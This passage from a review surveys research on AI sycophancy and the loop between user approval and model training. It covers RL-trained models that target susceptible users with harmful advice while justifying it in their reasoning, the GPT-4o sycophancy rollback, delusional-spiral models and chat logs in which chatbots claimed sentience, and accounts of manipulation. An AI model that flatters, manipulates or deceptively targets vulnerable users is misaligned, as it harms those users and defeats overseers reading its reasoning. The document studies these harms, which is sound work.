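In its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. One user, Pedro, has been off methamphetamine for three days and is struggling to stay awake at work. The model plans to help him avoid a relapse unless his profile includes gameable traits, in which case it reasons that he needs the drug to keep his job and plans not to mention the risks. Reinforcement learning (RL) had taught the model both the behaviour and a way to excuse it, which the researchers call *RL-induced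 motivated reasoning*.

Reasoning before replying rarely changed the model's advice. In an extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The model advised against taking the drug once in 20 attempts, the only time in the analysis that reasoning led it to drop harmful advice.

These findings come from reading examples, not from a systematic count, and the unusually insistent instructions may have encouraged elaborate justifications. A model's written reasoning also may not match the process that produces its answer, so it can't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But the examples suggest that a reviewer searching the scratchpad for bad intentions would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

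### What simulated users can show

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulation. For example, they told the model playing a gameable user who overspends that this user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. They also made the booking tool fail every time and the risky actions turn out well, and they acknowledge that both are unrealistic.

The researchers reply that the experiments need only a few users who approve of harmful replies, since the model can learn to target as few as 2% of users. People might approve of harmful replies because they like validation, can't see what the assistant did, or rate the reply before the harm appears. The researchers also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects with human raters in less serious tasks. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because the model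 usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. The researchers add that repeated training on real people's ratings would be costly and could be unethical in settings such as drug use.

Some evidence suggests that real users can approve of conversations that harm them. Anthropic examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might be undermining people's judgement. Severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations depending on the topic, but users tended to view potentially disempowering conversations favourably.

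The reply successfully defends a conditional claim that if some users reward harmful responses and the model can recognise those users, training on their ratings can teach it to exploit them. We can't tell from the experiments how many real users reward such responses, or how easily a model could identify them from their messages and profiles. Commercial developers also combine user approval with other reward signals that may keep its influence in check, though those signals failed to do so at OpenAI in April 2025.

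### The GPT-4o update

Besides the new reward signal based on users' ratings, the GPT-4o update included better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI says in its second account of the episode that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 6 from users, while a flattering reply scores 6 on the main signal and 9 from users.

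| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Training favours the flattering reply if users' ratings count for more than 40% of the total, and the honest reply otherwise.

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

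Before release, OpenAI's automated tests found no serious problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings. The model could therefore do well in the trial whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering.

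OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user trials went well. In its earlier account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Doing so should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with cases like Alice's, since she was still satisfied with her assistant long afterwards.

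Neither account gives a figure for how much sycophancy increased or separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The episode is consistent with the simulation results, but it doesn't show that user feedback alone caused the problem.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Several measures show that newer models are less sycophantic. OpenAI said the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5, according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. Parikh's comparison of 60 models found that newer ones gave way less often under pressure.

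Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a random sample of a million real conversations from March and April 2026, about 38,000 of which were requests for personal guidance. An automatic grader checked these for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or an unwillingness to disagree, and found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships made up only 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. For example, Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side of the story.

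People also challenged Claude more often about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people challenged it, compared with 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to write practice scenarios for its next models. During training, another copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's written principles, so the reward for these scenarios didn't depend on users' approval.

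To test the result, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other topics. Because these conversations had already gone wrong, the test doesn't measure how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary use. Anthropic also can't say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios, since many other things changed between the two models.

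Less detail is available about later models. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's claim that sycophancy fell further in Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's performance on user wellbeing as comparable to Opus 4.8's in its July 2026 system card, and Claude Sonnet 5's as similar to earlier models' in its June card. Wellbeing covers more than sycophancy, so these comparisons can't establish whether sycophancy has stopped falling.

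Independent tests suggest a substantial problem remains. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gave 11 models, including GPT-5, personal dilemmas that people posted on Reddit. Hindustan Times reports that the models' answers were nearly 50% more sycophantic than human commenters' answers. Current models also often yielded to pressure in a more recent test by Pulipaka and colleagues, which used deliberately hard scenarios. The percentages from different tests aren't comparable because each test defines sycophancy differently and uses different conversations.

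Tests now cover long conversations to some extent. Anthropic's guidance study graded whole conversations, and those about relationships averaged 22 turns, according to ThePrint. Tests that continue an existing conversation also show whether a model can recover after a bad start. In an earlier Anthropic wellbeing test of this kind, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. But the guidance study reports sycophancy by topic and by whether users objected, not by conversation length, so it can't show whether Claude becomes more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. It also filtered the sample for unique users, so it can't track anyone across conversations.

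An overall rate of 9% also can't show whether a model is sycophantic mainly toward susceptible people. Breaking the results down by topic revealed the high rates for relationships and spirituality. A developer looking for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced would have to give a model the same request with different user profiles and compare its replies, as they did with Mateo.

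## What the loop does to users' beliefs and conduct

Tests of sycophancy evaluate an assistant's replies but can't show how those replies affect users. The harm that has drawn the most attention is the *delusional spiral*, in which someone becomes dangerously confident of an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 such cases.

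A case like this can't show whether the chatbot caused the belief, since Torres might have become deluded anyway. Chandra and colleagues therefore ask whether flattery alone could produce a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly.

### A model of the delusional spiral

In their model, a user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is that they are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident of each claim. Each round of conversation has four steps:

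1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of voicing that view.
2. The bot privately looks up two pieces of evidence, such as two of the day's headlines.
3. The bot mentions one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering bot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and may make it up.
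4. The user updates her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

The cycle then repeats. A number called π sets how often the bot flatters. At π = 0.3, it flatters in 30% of rounds and is impartial in the rest. When it flatters, it supports whatever she said last. It does not aim to persuade her of either claim.

Each piece of evidence favours the true claim with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5. If the false claim were true, these chances would be reversed. A message in favour of a claim therefore multiplies the odds on it (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it isn't) by

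(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

One such message moves the user from 50% to 60% confidence. If she has heard 12 more messages for the falsehood than for the truth, her odds in favour of the falsehood are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, so she is more than 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral.

A bot that invents evidence could obviously cause one, so the more interesting case is a bot that always flatters but states only truths. The figures for this bot in the next few paragraphs are calculated from the paper's parameters, not reported in the paper.

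When the user voices the false view, the bot needs only one of its two pieces of evidence to support it. Both favour the truth 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the bot finds a true fact for the false view the other 64% of the time. An impartial bot would mention such a fact only 40% of the time. When the user voices the true view, the flattering bot supports the falsehood only if both pieces of evidence do, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If *q* is her confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next message supports it is

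0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

| Extra messages for the falsehood so far | User's confidence in it | Chance that the next message supports it |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% |
| 6 | 92% | 60% |

With an impartial bot, every figure in the last column would be 40%. While the user is undecided, the truthful flatterer misleads her no more often than an impartial bot would. Once she leans towards the truth, the flatterer helps her reach it sooner. But once her confidence in the falsehood passes about 71%, she drifts further towards it on average, and three unlucky messages at the start are enough to take her past that point. If the conversation could go on forever, the flatterer would, without saying anything untrue, at some point make her 99% sure of the falsehood about 15% of the time, compared with 0.8% for an impartial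 bot.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of flattery, with two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. *Naive* users take the bot to be impartial, while *informed* users know that it may flatter them and try to work out how often it does.

| | Bot may invent evidence | Bot states only truths |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive user** | Spirals become more common as flattery increases, reaching 50% of conversations when the bot always flatters | Fewer spirals, but still significantly more than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1 |
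| **Informed user** | Far fewer spirals, but more than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 | Fewer than for a naive user, but more than with an impartial bot when π is 0.2 or above |

The rate reaches 50% in the first cell because a bot that always invents its evidence gives the user no information about the world. She ends up certain of whichever view gains the lead, and that view is true half the time.

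Another simulation used a bot that made up evidence at random, to separate the effect of flattery from that of plain inaccuracy. This bot also led some naive users into a spiral, but at every level of π it led fewer than the flattering bot did. Random errors don't depend on what the user has said, so the user's mistakes don't feed back into the bot's next message.

An informed user can soon detect a bot that nearly always agrees with her. She then discounts its messages and stays undecided, which is why spirals become rarer again once π reaches 0.6. Occasional flattery is harder to notice. Selective truths are also harder to detect than inventions, so a bot that flatters her with selective truths is more dangerous to her than one that makes things up.

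Chandra and colleagues stress that warnings don't eliminate the risk, but probability theory shows that the remaining risk is low. When a Bayesian with a correct model of the bot becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most about one time in 100. Her rate of catastrophic spirals, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible, therefore can't exceed about 1%. The serious danger is to the naive "ideal Bayesian", who reasons flawlessly from the false assumption that the bot is impartial. In this model, most of the harm comes from flattery combined with misplaced trust.

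Real users may gain less from a warning. Torres and Allan Brooks, another man whose case drew wide coverage, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a small extra risk matters when hundreds of millions of people use a product.

One estimate based on the SycEval tests puts π at roughly 50–70% for leading models. This looks too high, since most of the answer changes those tests counted were corrections. But a lower figure is only partly reassuring, because naive users face some extra risk even when π is 10%, and flattery remains a risk to informed users as well when π is between 10% and 50%.

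The model covers the fast version of the loop, which runs within one conversation. The bot replies, the user's belief changes, and her next message shapes the next reply. The bot's tendency to flatter is fixed in advance, so the bot learns nothing and the model contains no approval signal.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or doctor, so the bot is her only source of evidence. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, propose a different model that includes outside evidence. They measure belief by the logarithm of the odds, *x*, which is zero when the user is undecided and positive when she leans towards the delusion. If neither view has a head start, her belief changes at the rate

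dx/dt = ax − 2r sinh(x)

The first term is the feedback that pushes her further in the direction she already leans. Its strength, *a*, is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes her and how much flattery moves her. The second term is her tendency to return to doubt, and the strength of that tendency depends on *r*.

If *a* is below 2r, doubt is strong enough that any leaning the user has fades. Above that threshold, the undecided state becomes unstable and she settles into one of two lasting beliefs. With r = 0.5, the threshold is 1. She settles at about 84% confidence in one view when a = 1.5, and at about 94% when a = 3.

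Ghosh and colleagues show that strong enough outside evidence can reverse a settled delusion. Their equation also implies that the push needed rises steeply with the strength of the feedback, a. Without the equation's random term, a steady push of about 0.33 is enough to dislodge the delusion at a = 1.5. Doubling the feedback to a = 3 raises this to about 2.5, more than seven times as much. If people respond similarly, relatives would do much better to step in early.

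The two models predict different effects from mild flattery. In Chandra and colleagues' model, even a little flattery adds some risk for a naive user, while in Ghosh and colleagues' model, flattery below the threshold does no lasting harm because the user's doubts keep returning. The difference comes from the models' assumptions about people, which neither paper tests on human subjects.

### Affirmation and the willingness to apologise

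Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did test people, using everyday quarrels instead of delusions. In the comparison that Hindustan Times reported, they first measured how often 11 models affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do, across 11,587 prompts. In one set of 2,000 Reddit posts, where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts is 0% only because the researchers selected them for that verdict, and individual people would probably side with the writer occasionally.

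They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total:

- In the first (804 people), participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI reply that either affirmed their behaviour or criticised it. Half of the replies were warm in tone and half were machine-like.
- The second (801 people) used the machine-like replies but told some participants that a human had written them.
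- In the third (800 people), participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
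| **Willingness to repair the relationship** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| **Rated quality of the reply** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| **Trust in the adviser's ability** | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in the adviser's integrity** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| **Willingness to return for similar advice** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people whose chatbot had affirmed them felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those whose chatbot had challenged them. They were also 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. An exploratory analysis suggests that this is partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their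 point of view.

Participants rated advice more highly when they thought a human had written it, but neither the supposed source nor the tone made a significant difference to how much sycophancy changed their judgement. Labelling advice as written by AI or giving it a colder style would therefore probably not protect people. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective, which fits the danger of misplaced trust described in the spiral model. Some participants called a chatbot fair or honest when it had merely echoed them.

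Cheng and colleagues found that the effects persisted after they controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. This challenges a common objection to the reports of spirals, that chatbots only harm people who were already vulnerable. The study is good evidence for mild shifts in judgement, but it can't show who would develop a delusion.

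The comparison also has no neutral condition. The adviser either approved or disapproved, because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The gap could therefore come from affirmation making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants, and the chatbots that agreed with them, may have been right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem, though people may care less about them than about real ones.

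Each participant had one session and reported their intentions straight afterwards. The effect could grow with repeated use, or it could fade by the next morning.

The experiments tested two links in the loop and found that the agent's reply both changed the user and raised the measures that developers use as approval signals. They don't show that users approved because their judgement had changed, since users may simply have enjoyed being agreed with. In either case, training on ratings reinforces affirmation, and the change in the user comes as a side effect.

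### Biased machines without flattery

An AI can also distort people's judgement by disagreeing with them. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked 50 people to judge whether the faces in a group of 12, shown for half a second, were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 answers chose "sad" for 65% of new groups.

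The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. A network that lacks better clues can improve its predictions of such answers by leaning towards the more common one. In the extreme case, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it called every group sad. When they used accurate labels with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3%.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They switched in 33% of the cases where the two answers differed. More importantly, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the network to 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last. Another group, who saw answers from people instead, switched in only 11% of such cases and developed no significant bias.

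Both the network's answers and participants' belief that they came from an AI contributed to the bias. When the researchers labelled the network's answers as human, participants still became biased, but less so, reaching 55% in the last block. Human answers labelled as AI had a similar effect.

The first group showed most of its bias early on (57% "sad" in the first block) and largely corrected it with practice (52% afterwards). The network learned from all of their answers, including the early ones, and passed on to new people a mistake that the first group had mostly stopped making. An assistant with an outdated profile can hold a user back in a similar way, but here the error also grew and affected other people.

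In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After people worked with it, their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the bias reached 5 points. People absorbed only a fraction of the algorithm's error, but they didn't notice how much it influenced them. They reported that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

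The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at the generated pictures, then chose again. The share who picked the white man rose from 32% to 38%, but did not rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

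The same mechanism can also help people. The accurate dot algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and they also improved on estimates they made before seeing the algorithm's answer. In the longer follow-up, the improvement grew with practice.

These experiments follow a bias from people into an AI through training, and then from the AI into other people. This is an important part of the slow version of the loop, and Glickman and Sharot call the result a feedback loop. But they don't describe retraining the AI on the second group's answers, so we don't know whether another round would have increased the bias. The experiments also don't test an influence incentive, because the network learned to predict people's answers, not to win their approval. The researchers didn't check how long the bias lasted once people stopped seeing the AI's answers.

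### Chat logs from people who spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. One participant came to believe that the chatbot was conscious and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another asked about physics and drugs, wrote at length as a prophet and tried to found a church.

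The researchers drew up 28 features to look for, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label the messages. Some of the results were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- Chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and credited the user or their ideas with grand significance in 37.5%.
- After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.
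- After a message from either side that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long.

The last two findings resemble the fast version of the loop, in which the user says something intimate, the chatbot responds in kind, and the conversation continues. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. Users who are already absorbed may both talk longer and become more intimate, so the chatbot's replies may not have kept them talking.

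The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, more than 70% and more than 80%. Both are less striking than they sound because the category includes summarising what the user has said, which occurred in 36.3% of messages and which any attentive assistant might do. The paper also doesn't compare these users with heavy chatbot users who stayed well, so it's impossible to tell from the logs whether sycophancy was more common in these conversations than elsewhere.

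Self-selection also limits the findings, because many participants came from a support group. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The sample can therefore show what a spiral looks like, but not how often one happens or who is at risk. The logs came without diagnoses, so the objection about prior vulnerability remains open. These users could have been unusually vulnerable, and the chatbot could still have made them worse.

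The automatic labels matched the researchers' majority judgement in 78% of a test sample, but agreement was close to chance for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Two researchers checked every message the model had flagged for a user's thoughts of suicide or violence, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. In the suicide and self-harm cases, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or enabled it 10% of the time. In the violence cases, it discouraged violence only 17% of the time. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often it encouraged the user in these cases, 17% in one place and a third in another.

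Most of the conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew, and 12% were with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations, but had too few such conversations to say whether the newer model was better.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Evidence on dependence comes from much more ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as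 distress at being separated from it) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes harm.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, socialised less and reported more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. This is the study's best-known result but also its weakest, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a bad month might use the chatbot more and see friends less without either causing the other. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists two research questions that the team registered in advance, both about the assigned mode and topic rather than the time people spent.

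The differences between the assigned conditions were small, and not all were in the direction one might expect. On a five-point scale, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.06 points lower with personal topics than with freely chosen ones. Personal topics were also associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale.

Even these comparisons are less clean than random assignment usually makes them, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for daily use, which the mode itself affected. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and the text version for 4.4. If a voice makes people more dependent partly by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes that part of the effect. With heavier use, the apparent advantage of voice over text shrank or disappeared.

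Across all conditions, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. These changes can't be attributed to the chatbot, because every participant used one. A holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

Participants' initial states strongly predicted their final ones. Those who began lonely or dependent mostly stayed that way, which supports the view that earlier circumstances matter more than a few minutes a day with a chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis and causation could run in either direction.

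Exposure was also low, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum the researchers had asked for. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants, by contrast, exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, though their 19 extreme cases can't establish a risk for everyone else. A four-week study at this level of use can't rule out serious dependence in a few heavy users.

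Chatbots can also help people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built for therapy and improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, since almost any attention may help, but the result makes it implausible that emotional conversations with chatbots are generally harmful. How the chatbot responds, for example by repeatedly reassuring the user, probably matters more than whether the conversation is emotional.

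Fang and colleagues' trial tests how the agent affects the person over weeks instead of minutes. It also records daily use, which a company might treat as a signal of approval. But the researchers fixed the differences between the chatbots at the start, so the trial doesn't test whether a chatbot that adapts to someone's growing dependence would deepen that dependence.

### Has anyone observed the whole loop?

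None of these studies follows the same people and the same agent through the full cycle and also establishes causation. The chat logs come closest for a single conversation, because they record each side responding to the other over months, but they have no comparison group. Retraining is a slower form of the cycle. OpenAI used user feedback to train its GPT-4o update, and the updated model was more sycophantic. Nobody measured how the users who gave that feedback had changed beforehand, or how the new model changed them afterwards.

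Two separate findings together make the loop plausible. Cheng and colleagues show that affirmation changes people's judgement and earns their approval, and Williams and colleagues show that training on approval can make a model affirm people more. However, Williams and colleagues' users were simulated, and paid study participants may not rate replies as customers do.

Even a complete cycle wouldn't prove that the loop reinforces itself, because its effects might level off instead of growing. Someone whose chatbot told them they were right might come back wanting more affirmation, or might get bored with an adviser that always agrees. The experiments measured willingness to return, but not whether people who returned wanted more affirmation than before.

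A direct test would have to vary the adaptation itself. One group could use an assistant that adjusts to their own reactions, while each person in a second group uses one that adjusts to the reactions of one person in the first group. Both groups would get about the same amount of flattery, but only the first would be in a loop with its assistant. If the first group's beliefs drifted further over several weeks, the loop would be the likely reason. Researchers could run the study on low-stakes opinions, such as which of two films is better, to avoid putting anyone's health or relationships at risk.

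## When influence on preferences is manipulation

An assistant can change someone's preferences without wronging them. A good teacher can give pupils a taste for novels they used to find dull, friends talk each other into taking up running, and people pay therapists to help them stop wanting things that hurt them. The fault in manipulation must therefore lie in how the influence works, what it leads to, or whether the person would accept it.

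Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons and evidence to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics one person might use to change another's mind, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and threatening to sulk. A good definition of manipulation should cover most of these without also covering teaching.

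### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the booking assistant that learned to talk users out of booking, because they never found out that the system was down. It doesn't fit Irving's nagging, which Tonya can hardly fail to notice. One repair is to require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, but Irving's intention is also obvious when he threatens to sulk unless he gets his way.

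Robert Noggle instead ties manipulation to a *faulty mental state*. In his 1996 version, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises it, manipulators try to make someone believe, want or feel something that violates what the manipulators take to be the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that fits. Someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but your fear is out of proportion to the risk. The account also explains why it may be fine to make Tonya feel guilty if she is planning something seriously wrong, since guilt is then appropriate. The threat to sulk is again a problem, because Tonya's mental states aren't faulty. She correctly believes that Irving will sulk and reasonably wants to avoid it. Noggle's early version is also hard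 to apply to an AI, because a trained policy may have no view about what people ought to feel.

On a third account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as well as people imagine. But the account misses many lies, because they work through reasoning. A buyer who is falsely told that a used car has had one careful owner may reason well from that claim and still make a bad purchase. The account also covers too much, because graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking can influence people without telling them anything new, and few would call them manipulative.

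Some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A surgeon has to say either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear the survival rate. Some writers conclude that deliberately choosing the more effective wording isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still may not shove a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, an assistant has to phrase its replies somehow, but that doesn't excuse training it to use whatever phrasing keeps people talking.

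The last account, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), adds to the definition of manipulation that the influence targets and *exploits weaknesses* in how a person makes decisions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. An airline customer asks a chatbot whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher *because* money was tight.

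Defining manipulation only as exploiting people's weaknesses is too broad. Making organ donation the default exploits people's inertia, and many consider that harmless or good. The definition is also too narrow, because a convincing lie works on people with no particular weakness.

None of these accounts covers every case, but in most of the clear cases the influence bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its flaws instead of giving the person better information. Susser and colleagues think this is wrong mainly because it undermines people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy and can't infer it from the definition of manipulation.

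### What a learned policy can satisfy

Philosophers wrote these definitions with human manipulators in mind. For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe four dimensions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

The training setup creates an *incentive* if the system can earn more reward by changing the person. This is narrower than the influence incentive in the formal models, which includes side effects. If the best policy for a video site also ruins viewers' sleep, but their tiredness doesn't affect its score, the site has no incentive in the narrower sense to make them tired. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because training may never produce the policy that exploits it. It isn't necessary either, since a language model can pick up manipulative phrases by imitating novels and web pages. Some incentives to change people are welcome. Software that chooses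 maths exercises would be useless if it had no incentive to change what pupils believe about maths.

*Intent* is the hardest dimension to establish. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has it if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, whether or not it is conscious. The robots that calculated how bad advice would lower a person's trust had intent in this sense, because their designers wrote the planning into the program. Nobody can read a language model's plans from its weights in the same way. One possible test is to change which behaviour wins approval and see whether the model adapts. If it kept flattering someone who clearly hated flattery, the flattery would look like a habit, while switching to another way of winning approval would look more like a plan. Even this test could mislead, because a model can adapt its behaviour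 without planning, as the model that learned to target users by their favourite colour did by using only an association.

Leaving intent out of the definition also has a drawback, because a single harmful reply produced by chance could then count as manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a middle position on human manipulation, suggesting that manipulators need only pursue an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. That description could fit a company that trains a model on approval and never checks how the model gets it.

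A policy can easily satisfy *covertness* without concealing anything, because few users know how an assistant produces its replies. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed sexual role-play and intrusions on their privacy, but often missed flattery or took it for normal chatbot behaviour.

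Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and agree to it are being persuaded, while those who know and don't agree are being coerced. The claim about coercion seems wrong, because coercion leaves people with only one option, and someone who notices that a feed is influencing them to stay up late can still switch it off. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, take the more plausible view that people can be manipulated even when they know about it.

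On one definition, an action *harms* someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. As with the formal definition of influence, it is hard to choose a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, and someone also has to judge which outcome is better.

So a learned policy can satisfy every dimension of manipulation except intent without having anything like a mind. As a practical substitute for intent, researchers can test whether the policy produces the behaviour reliably, meaning regularly and more often when it increases reward. They can do this without settling what intent, if any, the model has.

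### Four standards for a changed preference

These dimensions don't cover whether the person would accept the preference they end up with. Their earlier self, their later self or an informed version of them could judge this. A fourth possible standard is their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a change that comes from experience but resent the same change if a stranger engineered it.

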